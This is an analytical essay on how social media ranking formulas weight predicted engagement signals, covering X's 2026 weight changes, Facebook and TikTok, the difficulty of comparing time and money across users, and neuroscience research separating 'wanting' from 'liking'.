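The claim still scores higher than the photo under the 2026 weights, but only by 0.170 to 0.135. A 0.1% chance that the user will press "not interested" on the claim is enough to reverse the order.

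According to Antipov, the weight on reports multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. X's developers explained this in a comment they added to the code the day after the release, to correct the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. X also explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the weight has to be large for reports to affect the score at all. On those figures, the average report term subtracts less than half of what the average like term adds.

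X is right about the arithmetic, but its explanation makes it harder to interpret the weights as measures of value. In an expected value, the probability already accounts for how rare an event is, so the weight should depend only on how good or bad the event would be. An insurer doesn't put a higher value on a house because fires are rare. If X raises a weight because an action is rare, the weight partly serves to give that signal a noticeable effect alongside more common ones.

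Rarer actions can reflect stronger feeling. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, suggests that shares may count for more because they take more effort than a single tap. But an action can also be rare because people seldom have a reason to take it. For example, a woman may love a photo of her sister's new baby but have nobody to send it to.

X also changes some weights depending on who is involved. If two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply from one to the other's original post rises from 5 to 20. After adding up the weighted predictions, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and progressively lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. These last two steps adjust the mix of posts in the feed, so the final order doesn't depend only on how much the user is estimated to want each post.

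### Viewing time and the change of October 2026

In the August code, predicted viewing time could add more to the score than a predicted like, even though each second had a weight of only 0.004 and it took 125 seconds to equal one certain like. This is because seconds are large numbers compared with probabilities. A predicted stay of 10 seconds added 0.04 to the score, while a 2% chance of a like added 0.01.

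A signal's influence on the order depends on its weight multiplied by how much its predictions differ between posts. In an invented example, predicted stays range from 3 to 30 seconds, so time can separate two posts' scores by up to 0.108, while the predicted chance of a like ranges from 0 to 10%, so likes can separate them by at most 0.05. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the model may rescale its predictions, but the example shows why we can't rank signals by their weights alone.

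In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to the platform's algorithm. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* describes a retrieval model meant to find candidate posts that users will read from beginning to end, and then a ranking model that better predicts how long users will view a post.

Either change could make time more influential without changing its weight. When a model can't predict which posts will hold a user's attention, its predictions are all close to the average, so time adds about the same amount to every score and barely affects the order. If a better model predicts 3 seconds for one post and 30 for another, the same weight of 0.004 has more effect on the order. The retrieval model could have a larger effect, because a post it doesn't select may never get a score. But short posts, like short videos, are easier to finish,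 so choosing posts that people read to the end may not favour the ones that hold them longest.

X has not disclosed how much weight the new models get relative to likes, replies and other signals, or whether all users have them. Musk also shared a chart of rising "user active seconds", but nobody has independently verified the figures. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that he gave no evidence separating the new models' effect from that of other changes. Even a confirmed rise would mainly show that the models do what they were built to do, which is find posts people view for longer.

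A logging error can have the same effect as a change in the weights. Musk admitted in a post that X had counted time spent on videos twice on iPhones, and he expected the fix to reduce the number of poor clips in people's feeds, according to Playtech.ro's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste*. If the log records a four-second pause as eight seconds, the system learns to value that clip roughly as if X had doubled the weight on video time.

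The weights have kept changing since August. Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. His figures are unconfirmed. He describes the penalty for "not interested" as having grown, which is true of the number itself and of the change from the week before. Measured in likes, though, the penalty has shrunk since August, from 86 to 79. If the weights on replies and reposts stayed the same, the higher weight on likes would also put the owl photo narrowly ahead of the provocative claim, by 0.177 to 0.174, without any change in the photo or the user's feelings about it.

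Published weights also leave out the data behind the predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that the data matter much more than the code, because different algorithms trained on the same behaviour usually act more alike than the same algorithm trained on different behaviour. An outsider can therefore see that X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, but can't work out from this which posts will benefit.

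### Facebook and TikTok

Facebook had earlier given conversation a heavy weight. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents showing that a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. It also reported that Facebook had been worried about a fall in commenting and original posting during 2017. The new weights therefore served a business need as well as reflecting a theory about what people find meaningful.

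Facebook's treatment of the angry emoji shows how much can depend on a single weight. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents and interviews with employees. The investigation found that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes from 2017, so an angry face raised a post as much as a heart did. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the newspaper, users then saw less misinformation and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

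TikTok's formula became public in December 2021, when The New York Times described an internal document written for non-technical staff. In simplified form, it was

score = *P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play).

*P* is again a probability, *E* is the expected playing time and *V* is the value that TikTok assigns. The newspaper did not publish the values. The document listed retention and time spent as the company's goals, so these "values" were meant to keep people on the service, whether or not they also measured what a video was worth to the viewer.

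### How companies choose the weights

*Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party guide to Twitter's 2023 code, describes how Twitter first set weights based on how common each action was, then adjusted them to suit its goals. In the first step, if users like 5% of the posts they see and reply to 0.2%, a reply needs 25 times the weight of a like for both actions to contribute equally to the average score. This gives a workable starting point, but it uses no information about how much users value the posts.

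Engineers then usually adjust the weights through A/B tests. A team might raise the weight on replies by 10% for some users and look at how many come back, how long they stay, how much they post and how often they report something. Testing every combination of just three settings for each of 20 weights would take about 3.5 billion tests, so engineers change a few weights at a time and rely on experience for the rest.

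Mick's record of the "not interested" weight seems to show this kind of adjustment. The weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, growing by exactly 10% each time. Such round steps suggest that somebody was adjusting the weight and watching the results, since fresh estimates of how much people dislike irrelevant posts would be unlikely to change by exactly 10% twice.

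Test results alone rarely determine which weights a company chooses. Suppose that a higher weight on replies raises the share of users who return the next day by 0.1% but lowers total viewing time by 0.3%. A company that earns its money from advertising may reject the change, while one that sells subscriptions may accept it. Even if the two companies had identical users, they would then give different weights to the same reply by the same person. The weight measures how useful the reply is to the company's goal, so the difference doesn't mean that either company has mismeasured the person's preference.

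There is a reasonable case for choosing weights by their effect on retention. The alternative is often a guess by the engineers, and a retention test at least checks that guess against something users do later and more deliberately than clicking. If people return to services they value, weights that increase retention will tend to favour posts they value. But the resulting score can still be a poor measure of interest. If replies have a high weight because they send notifications that bring other users back, the score mainly reflects how replies help the company grow, and only weakly reflects how much the person replying wanted the post.

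### Value, noise and strategy

Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg set out what a designer should consider in *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023). They describe each behaviour by three properties:

- *Value-faithfulness* is how well the behaviour indicates that the user values the item.
- *Noisiness* is how much error there is in the system's prediction of the behaviour.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for producers, the people who make the content, to manipulate the behaviour.

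In their model, users do better when the system gives more weight to behaviours that are faithful and less noisy. Producers do better when it gives more weight to behaviours that are faithful and hard to manipulate, because they waste less effort on manipulation.

The signal that best reflects what a user values may still be a poor one to rely on if its predictions are noisy. Suppose a system has to choose between a post the user values and one she doesn't. On average, the predicted chance of a like is 4 percentage points higher for the valued post, and the error in that difference has a standard deviation of 4 points. The predicted chance of a private share is 1 point higher on average, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, ranking by predicted likes alone puts the valued post first 84% of the time, and ranking by predicted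 shares alone does so 69% of the time.

The best weight for each signal is proportional to its average difference divided by the square of its error. This is 4/16 for likes and 1/4 for shares, so the two should have equal weights. With those weights, the combined score gets the order right 87% of the time. If a manager decides that a share shows real enthusiasm and gives it ten times the weight of a like, accuracy drops to 75%, which is worse than ignoring shares altogether. The manager may be right about what a share means and still make the feed worse, because the system predicts shares too inaccurately to justify such a large weight.

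Producers' strategic behaviour further complicates the choice of weights. Under Twitter's revised weights of 2023, a producer who raised the chance of a reply by one percentage point gained as much as one who raised the chance of a like by 27 points. Ending a post with "Tell me I'm wrong" is much easier than making it that much more likeable. A large weight on replies therefore encourages producers to solicit them, and replies become a less accurate measure of preference as more posts do so.

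X seems to have run into this problem. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click and, according to its own description, does not count predicted replies towards the ranking of a post labelled for reply bait. He could not confirm that the rule was active, because one of the switches was missing from the public code.

Value-faithfulness is the hardest of the three properties to measure. A company can estimate noise by comparing predictions with what users did, and it can look for manipulation by watching how producers respond to a new weight. But it needs evidence from outside the log, such as a survey, to find out whether a reply indicates value. The analysis by Milli, Pierson and Garg is therefore most useful to a company that already has such evidence.

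### Competing for engagement

Facebook's 2018 change gave producers a strong reason to adapt. According to an internal document about political parties in Europe, reported by The Wall Street Journal, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. This is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, but it suggests that the weights affected what people wrote as well as which posts they saw.

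*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations and can spend effort on quality, which readers value, or on tricks such as clickbait, which readers dislike. In the model, both raise engagement, but readers tolerate tricks only if the item is still worth their time overall.

The model predicts that quality and tricks rise together. Suppose that a plain post is worth 1 to a reader, each unit of quality adds 1 and each unit of tricks subtracts 1. A creator who adds no quality can use only one unit of tricks before readers leave, while a creator who adds three units of quality can use four. Quality and tricks were also positively correlated in data from Twitter. An item with clickbait may therefore still have value, and high engagement doesn't show how much of an item's appeal came from quality.

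In the same example, ranking by engagement can leave readers worse off than random recommendations. If tricks take no effort, every creator uses as many as readers will tolerate. The post with three units of quality is then worth 1 + 3 − 4 = 0 to its reader, because the tricks cancel everything the reader would have gained. With random recommendations, creators gain nothing by investing in quality or tricks, so they publish plain posts, which have no added quality but are worth 1.

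In the model, making tricks less worthwhile for creators can lower the average quality of what people read. Creators invest in quality partly because it lets them get away with more tricks, so when tricks become less worthwhile, creators have less reason to invest in quality. Readers may still gain more from losing the tricks than they lose in quality, so this isn't a reason for platforms to tolerate clickbait. But a platform can't predict the effect of a new weight from its existing logs alone, because creators made the posts in those logs in response to the old weights.

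## Whether an hour means the same from different people

A company that judges its ranking formula by total viewing time treats a minute of viewing as equally beneficial to every user, although its viewing logs contain no evidence that it is.

Whether an hour means the same from different people matters when one decision affects many users, such as choosing a ranking formula, dropping a feature or training a single model on everybody's behaviour. It doesn't matter much when the system fills one person's feed, because it can show football to one user and cookery to another without deciding which of them cares more.

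### Ana and Ben

Suppose a service has two features, X and Y, and can keep only one. Ana spends 60 minutes a day on X and 40 on Y. Ben spends 4 minutes on X and 12 on Y. If time reflects preference at all, Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, so the service has to decide whose preference is stronger.

| Rule | X | Y | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the minutes | 60 + 4 = 64 | 40 + 12 = 52 | X |
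| Add up each person's share of time | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15 | Y |
| Count Ben's minute as three of Ana's | 60 + 12 = 72 | 40 + 36 = 76 | Y |

Adding up the minutes assumes that a minute is worth the same to Ana and Ben. Ana uses the service about six times as much as Ben, so she has about six times as much influence.

If we add up shares, we assume that the service as a whole is worth the same to Ana and Ben. Ana's 100 minutes and Ben's 16 each count as one unit, so a minute of Ben's is worth 6.25 of Ana's. That may be right if Ben is busy and makes time for the service every day, but not if he only opens it in supermarket queues.

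To use the last rule, we have to assume we know how many of Ana's minutes one of Ben's is worth. Y wins if the number is more than 2.5, and X wins if it is less. We can't tell from the log which is true.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that observation can't establish whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does, so any such comparison involves a value judgement. The gambles described earlier don't make the comparison possible, because they measure each person's preferences on a separate scale. We can set staying at home to 0 and a concert to 1 for both Ana and Ben, but that doesn't mean the concert would give them equal pleasure.

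Multiplying people's minutes instead of adding them removes the need for an exchange rate. X scores 60 × 4 = 240 and Y scores 40 × 12 = 480. If we counted Ben's minute as three of Ana's, or as thirty, both products would grow by the same factor and Y would still score higher. But this rule assumes that equal percentage changes matter equally to everyone, so a rise from 1 minute to 3 for Ben would count as much as a rise from 60 to 180 for Ana.

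### Pricing an hour at the wage

One could compare different people's hours by valuing each hour at the person's wage. Someone who browses the web for an hour when she could have earned $20 presumably expects the browsing to be worth at least $20 to her. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow (2006), in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*, used this idea to estimate what the internet was worth to Americans. Spending was a poor guide because internet access made up only about 0.2% of consumer spending in 2004, while people spent about 10% of their leisure time online.

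They wanted to measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would give up for something and what she actually gives up. In their model people get satisfaction from combining purchases with time, and the main cost of an hour online is the wage, *W*. With a straight-line demand curve, a simplified version of the calculation is

surplus = *W* × *L* / (2*ε*).

*L* is the number of hours a person spends online in a year. *ε* is the elasticity, the percentage by which those hours would fall if the cost of an hour rose by 1%. If the hours fall in a straight line as the cost rises, they reach zero once the cost has risen by *W*/*ε*. The surplus is the area of a triangle with that height and base *L*.

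Suppose a woman earns $20 an hour and spends 520 hours a year online. If *ε* is 2, her surplus is 20 × 520 / 4 = $2,600. If *ε* is 1, because she has no good substitute for the internet, the same hours give her a surplus of $5,200.

To estimate the elasticity, Goolsbee and Klenow compared people with different wages. An hour online costs a high earner more, so she should spend fewer hours there, and the steepness of that fall shows how readily people would replace the internet with something else. Their result was a surplus of $2,500 to $3,800 for American households in 2004, according to Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*

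The comparison works only if high and low earners who are similar in other measured ways enjoy the internet equally. If high earners liked it more, time online would fall less steeply as wages rise, and the method would underestimate the elasticity and overestimate the surplus.

Some of the errors about individuals may cancel out in a national total, but comparing two people is harder. If Ben is a lawyer who earns $60 an hour and Ana is a shop assistant who earns $20, valuing their time at their wages counts each of his minutes as three of hers. The service then keeps Y, which Ben prefers, because he is better paid.

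A defender of the method could reply that we should also allow for how much a dollar is worth to each of them. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so that $3 is worth as much to Ben as $1 is to Ana. Then the difference in wages cancels out, and X wins because their minutes count equally. The choice between the features therefore depends on how much we assume a dollar is worth to each person, which we can't determine from their wages.

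The wage is also the right price for an hour only if the person could work an hour more or less at that rate. Many people can't:

- A father who cares for a disabled son may have forty free minutes a day, and each of them may be worth far more to him than his wage suggests.
- A woman who has lost her job has plenty of free hours and would gladly sell them, but nobody is buying.
- A retired man has no wage at all. If we enter a zero in the formula, it gives him no surplus from the internet however much he enjoys it.
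- A patient who spends a month in hospital gives up little by spending all day online, but messages from friends may be the best part of her day.

The patient's case shows that people who give up little to spend time on something may still strongly prefer it. However, her long hours are poor evidence of a strong preference.

### What people want in return for giving up Facebook

A more direct method is to offer people money to stop using a service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a specified payment. The offers ranged from $1 to $1,000. The researchers carried out the choices of one respondent in every 200, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

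The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. The 95% confidence intervals ($32 to $72 and $27 to $52) overlap considerably, so the fall may be due to chance.

Heavier users valued Facebook more. The time people spent on it each week was a significant predictor of this value, as were their number of friends and how often they posted, liked and commented. This supports using time to compare people, although it doesn't show that twice the time means twice the value. People who also used Instagram or YouTube valued Facebook less, probably because they had alternatives, while women and older people valued it more.

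Corrigan and colleagues ran auctions in which people bid the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their Facebook accounts. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. In the first auction, 122 people at an American college bid for periods of up to a week. Those who posted status updates or sent event invitations more often wanted more money, but those who posted photos more often wanted less. The researchers suggest that people who mainly share photos could easily do so elsewhere. Treating every kind of posting as a sign of attachment to Facebook would therefore have overstated how much these people valued it.

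In the year-long auctions, students' usable bids had an average of $2,076 but a median of $200, because a few bids were very large. The estimate of a typical bid therefore depends heavily on how we combine people's answers. Counting every dollar equally gives the highest bidders the same kind of influence that Ana has when we add up minutes.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) also measured how people's lives changed after they left Facebook. The researchers recruited 2,743 American users and asked how much they would need to be paid to go without it for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median was $100. About 61% asked for less than $102, and the researchers randomly assigned these users either to be paid for deactivating or to a control group.

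Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised, and their reported well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment they used Facebook less than the control group did and wanted less money to give it up again.

Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual valuations may overstate consumer surplus. Problems with self-control could explain part of any overstatement, but people may also have found replacements they hadn't thought of when they named their price. The experiment left out everyone who asked for $102 or more, so it can't show how the people who valued Facebook most would have fared without it.

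These payments are small compared with wages. Everyone in the experiment had asked for less than $102, and those who left Facebook gained an average of about 28 hours over the four weeks, so the payment was less than $3.70 an hour. A wage is meant to measure what a person gives up by spending an hour on something, while the payment compensates only for what Facebook offers beyond the next-best use of that hour. In the earlier formula, the surplus per hour is *W*/(2*ε*), so a wage of $20 and an elasticity of 2.75 would give about $3.64. A high elasticity is plausible for a single website, which is easier to replace than the whole internet. Adding up minutes doesn't measure this surplus, because it counts an hour on an easily replaced service the same as an hour on one that the person would badly miss.

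Money and time diverge even more when we compare different services. In larger surveys with hypothetical payments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans about losing a whole category of services for a year. The medians for 2017 were:

| Category | Payment wanted for a year without it |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Online maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Social media | $322 |

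Maps are worth eleven times as much as social media on this measure, though presumably few people spend close to eleven times as long using them. The researchers suggest that many people need search, email and maps for their jobs. The exact amounts are rough, however. Facebook users in the first experiment wanted $38 to give up Facebook for one month, or about $453 over a year, which is more than the $322 for all social media. The survey may have included people who rarely use social media, and its payments were hypothetical.

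*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes a measure of economic welfare that uses a broader basket of goods, both conventional and digital.

#### A dollar doesn't mean the same to everyone either

In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) made similar offers to 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. They offered $5 to $100 for a month without Facebook and could check whether the people they paid stayed away. At $5, 81% refused, and the share fell to 24% at $100.

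The median was $31 overall, but it ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. An extra $11 buys more in Romania and makes a bigger difference to a typical household there, so Romanians may give up more to get it. The gap therefore doesn't show that Norwegians care five times as much about Facebook.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that poorer people and poorer countries gained more from digital services relative to their incomes, and in some cases in absolute terms. They also repeat an argument from Goolsbee and Klenow that low-wage workers should use more free services, because they have less money for other things and may give up less pay for each hour they spend. If so, adding up minutes will tend to overstate the preferences of people with low wages, and adding up dollars will tend to understate them. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in showing that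 its free services reduce inequality, so independent replication is desirable. But the problem with comparing dollars doesn't depend on their result.

### Heavy users supply much of the data

A small group of people produces a large share of the activity that platforms record. The Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. Viewing time is probably less concentrated, because a day has only 24 hours, but it can still be very uneven.

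Suppose a service has 100 users. Ten of them watch for three hours a day and the other ninety watch for ten minutes. The heavy users watch 1,800 minutes a day in total and everyone else watches 900, so a tenth of the users account for two-thirds of the time.

This affects how the company reads its A/B tests. A new formula might increase viewing by 3% among the heavy users and reduce it by 4% among the rest. The first group would add 54 minutes and the second would lose 36, so total viewing would rise by 18 minutes, or 0.7%. The company would see a success even though nine in ten users watched less.

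It also affects what the models learn. If every view is one training example, and views are about equally long, two-thirds of the examples come from the ten heavy users. Training reduces the average error across all examples, so errors in predicting those users count most. A personalised model can still learn that a particular light user loves opera, but it has few examples from her. Where her own history is thin, the model has to rely on patterns from other people, and most of those patterns come from heavy users.

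The extra weight that heavy users get matters because, at least in politics, they seem to want different things from everyone else. Barberá and Rivero, in *Political discussions on Twitter during elections are dominated by those with extreme views*, studied 12,000 Spanish users during the 2011 general election and 50,000 American users during the 2012 presidential election. People at either end of the ideological scale produced a disproportionate share of the discussion. A system that used those discussions to learn what people interested in politics want would have learned mostly from people with unusual views.

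Very active users can also influence how others behave. On the Facebook pages of German political parties, they became opinion leaders and helped determine which topics came up. Later users reacted to discussions that the very active users had shaped, so the data from light users partly reflected the interests of heavy ones.

### What normalising each user gains and loses

The usual remedy is to normalise each user's behaviour against that person's own total or average. One way is to add up shares, as with Ana and Ben. Another is to give each person the same total weight in training, however many videos they watch. In the service with 100 users, the ten heavy users would then have 10% of the influence instead of 67%. If the company averaged each person's percentage change in the A/B test, it would see a fall of 3.3% instead of a rise of 0.7%.

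Normalising also corrects for reading speed. A slow reader spends longer on every article, so each article's share of his total time stays the same.

Averaging percentage changes gives a lot of influence to people for whom there is very little data. Someone who watches one minute on Monday and two on Tuesday has doubled her viewing, perhaps because a friend sent her a link. The average counts this as much as a heavy user's increase from three hours to six. Companies can limit the problem by leaving out people with very little activity, but then those people have no influence on the result.

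A more serious problem is that normalising removes real differences in how much people care, as do the percentiles used to correct watch time. Suppose Ana is housebound and the service is her main contact with the outside world, while Ben would hardly notice if it closed. Dividing by each person's total treats the service as equally important to both. Counting only how many users return the next day has the same effect, because Ana and Ben each count as one returning user.

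The assumption that every user gets the same total value is probably wrong, because heavier Facebook users in the payment experiments wanted more money to leave. But comparing raw minutes means assuming that value rises in strict proportion to time, which is also hard to defend. People usually start with what they most want to watch, so the third hour of an evening probably adds less than the first.

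One compromise is to let each person's influence grow more slowly than their time, for example with its square root. Ana's 100 minutes then give her a weight of 10, and Ben's 16 give him a weight of 4. If we split each person's weight in proportion to the time they spent on each feature, X gets 6 from Ana and 1 from Ben, while Y gets 4 from Ana and 3 from Ben, so the two features tie at 7. If value grows slightly faster with time than the square root does, the service should keep X, and if it grows slightly more slowly, it should keep Y.

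## Wanting and liking in the brain

The rules for comparing Ana and Ben all assume that each of them spends more time on whatever they value more. Research on how brains respond to rewards gives reason to doubt this even for a single person. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews three decades of evidence that one brain process makes an animal pursue a reward and another makes the reward pleasant. If people work the same way, someone could feel strongly drawn to her feed without enjoying it much, and her clicks and minutes would mainly reflect that attraction.

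### Two brain processes and a considered goal

"Liking", in quotation marks, is the pleasure of having a reward, such as the taste of sugar. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward and especially of the cues an animal has learned to associate with it. Either can happen without a person being conscious of it. Wanting in the ordinary sense, written without quotation marks, means having a considered goal, such as learning Spanish or going to bed by eleven.

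Suppose a woman has decided to finish a report by noon. A red badge appears on an app on her phone, and she spends three minutes on posts that bore her. The badge triggered "wanting" that conflicted with her goal, and the posts gave her almost no "liking", but the log records one three-minute visit.

Usually the three go together. A hungry man wants his dinner in every sense and enjoys it when it comes. In addiction, the three don't seem to go together, and in 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed an explanation. In susceptible people, repeated and intermittent drug use makes a brain system that uses the chemical dopamine more reactive, and the change can last for months or years after they stop. Dopamine drives "wanting" but not "liking", so cues for the drug trigger stronger urges while the drug gives no more pleasure than before. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal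 has ended, even if they sincerely want to quit and no longer expect to enjoy the drug much. The theory doesn't apply to everyone who uses a drug. Of the people who try heroin, only 25% to 40% become addicted.

Whether an app can change anyone's brain in this way is a separate and much less settled question. But even if no app ever does, the claim about dopamine matters for interpreting engagement, because if pursuit and pleasure depend on different processes, a measure of pursuit may not accurately reflect pleasure.

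### Pleasure without pursuit

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge did too, as he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). To test the idea, he needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on whether an animal went after the reward.

He measured "liking" by facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar expressions. Researchers can put a solution directly into a rat's mouth and watch its reaction, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to get the taste. "Wanting" is easier to observe. Researchers measure it with animal counterparts of clicks and time spent, such as how quickly an animal approaches a reward, how hard it works for it, or which obstacles it will cross to get it.

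Robinson and Berridge report that drugs that block dopamine receptors left reactions to sweetness, including lip-licking, unchanged, which suggests that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine connections. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in two key reward areas never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but their faces still showed normal "liking" when a sweet solution entered their mouths. Judging these rats by what they sought out would have wrongly suggested that they didn't like sugar.

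There is some evidence that lip-licking is related to pleasure and isn't only a reflex, like a knee jerk. After training gave the same rats an aversion to a sweet taste, they gaped at it and shook their heads, so their expression depended on what the taste had come to mean to them as well as on its chemistry. These reactions still don't show what, if anything, a rat feels.

Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, tested the opposite case. Their mutant mice had only 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine away, which raised the level of dopamine between their brain cells to 70% above normal. When the mice ran down a runway for a sweet reward, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and took a more direct route. They also learned the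 task in fewer trials. But the mutants did not show more "liking" expressions than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

The mutant mice wanted sugar more, as their speed suggested, but they did not enjoy it more. The mutation had affected them all their lives, however, so it may also have changed their development, and some of their speed may have come from learning the task better.

Other experiments used mice genetically engineered to be unable to make dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain*, a review, describes how these mice learned where to find food in a maze if they were first given caffeine, which got them moving through a mechanism other than dopamine. When a drug later restored their dopamine, they went to the right place, which showed that they had learned. The experimenters concluded that mice can like rewards and learn about them without dopamine, but need it to seek them.

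*Putting desire on a budget* gives a rival account of what dopamine does to behaviour. On this account, changes in dopamine don't alter which food animals prefer when food is freely available, but they do alter how hard an animal will work when its preferred food takes effort to get. Extra dopamine makes animals less deterred by effort, without necessarily making the food more attractive. The two accounts disagree about what happens inside the animal, but under both it can work harder for a reward that gives it no more pleasure. They may make different predictions about a video feed. If dopamine matters mainly when a reward takes effort, it should have less influence on whether a person keeps watching a feed that plays the next video by itself than on whether she gets out of bed to fetch her phone.

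### Rats drawn to a painful rod

In the sugar experiments, the animals pursued something they also "liked". *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) reports that rats can also be made to pursue something that hurts them.

Researchers used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala respond to light. This region helps give rewards and threats their motivational force. An optical fibre carried laser light to the neurons. A metal rod that gave electric shocks stuck out from one wall of the cage, and the laser came on whenever a rat moved within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats received a virus that did not make their neurons respond to light.

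The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many of them kicked bedding towards it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. The stimulated rats kept returning, and in 20-minute sessions they took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed the rod, sometimes getting shocks on the mouth or tongue.

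Several further tests help to show what kind of attraction this was:

- When the researchers hid the rod behind a large block, all five of the stimulated rats they tested climbed over it again and again to reach the rod.
- The rats poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks, at least three times as often as they did for a sound from their home cage.
- A wooden block and a nearly identical rod without electricity did not attract them, even with the laser on, so the laser did not simply make rats touch and chew whatever was nearby.
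- When the laser stayed off, they touched the rod, got a shock and almost entirely stopped chewing it. Seven of eight cut their approaches and touches to less than half.

The rats startled and pulled away at each shock as the controls did, which suggests that the shocks still hurt. Warlow and colleagues did not measure facial "liking" for the rod, so their evidence that the rats didn't enjoy it is less direct than the evidence from sugar.

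The rats may have put up with the shocks partly because the laser itself felt good, but this apparently doesn't explain most of their attraction to the rod. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, examined this by letting rats switch on the laser with no rod present. About 60% did so, some at very high rates, and the rest ignored it. Yet the rats that ignored the laser had been drawn to the rod nearly as strongly. In the group where the laser stimulated only neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor, they had taken about 14 shocks a day, against 17 for the rats that worked for the laser. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but only four rats in this group had ignored the laser, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

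The study also replicated the main result. Rats with D1 stimulation took more than 14 shocks a day, while control rats took fewer than two. Since Berridge took part in both experiments, a replication by another laboratory would be more convincing.

Warlow and colleagues gave other rats a choice between sugar and cocaine, and paired the laser with one of them. By the fourth day, those rats chose the laser-paired reward 87% of the time, while control rats chose the two about equally often. The researchers had decided which reward each rat would prefer, so its choices were weak evidence of how much it would have valued sugar or cocaine without the laser.

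The shock-rod experiment stimulated the amygdala directly with a laser, which recommender systems do not do. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, argues that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. This is a fair criticism of applying the shock-rod result directly to TikTok. The animal experiments show that pursuit and pleasure can separate, but not how often they do so in healthy people using their phones.

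### Evidence from people

According to Robinson and Berridge, experiments in humans show that drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards, including addictive drugs, without reducing how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

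In another experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One delivered a salt solution and the other a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The presses therefore revealed a preference the users didn't know they had. It would be odd to call the presses the better guide to what the users valued, since they got no pleasure from the drug and had no conscious desire for it. But questionnaires can also miss this kind of "wanting", because people may be unable to report it.

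*Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence that dopamine affects "liking" as well as "wanting" when people listen to music. In this double-blind study, each participant received three treatments in separate sessions: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both people's enjoyment of music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both. If dopamine affected only "wanting", the drugs should have changed motivation but not enjoyment.

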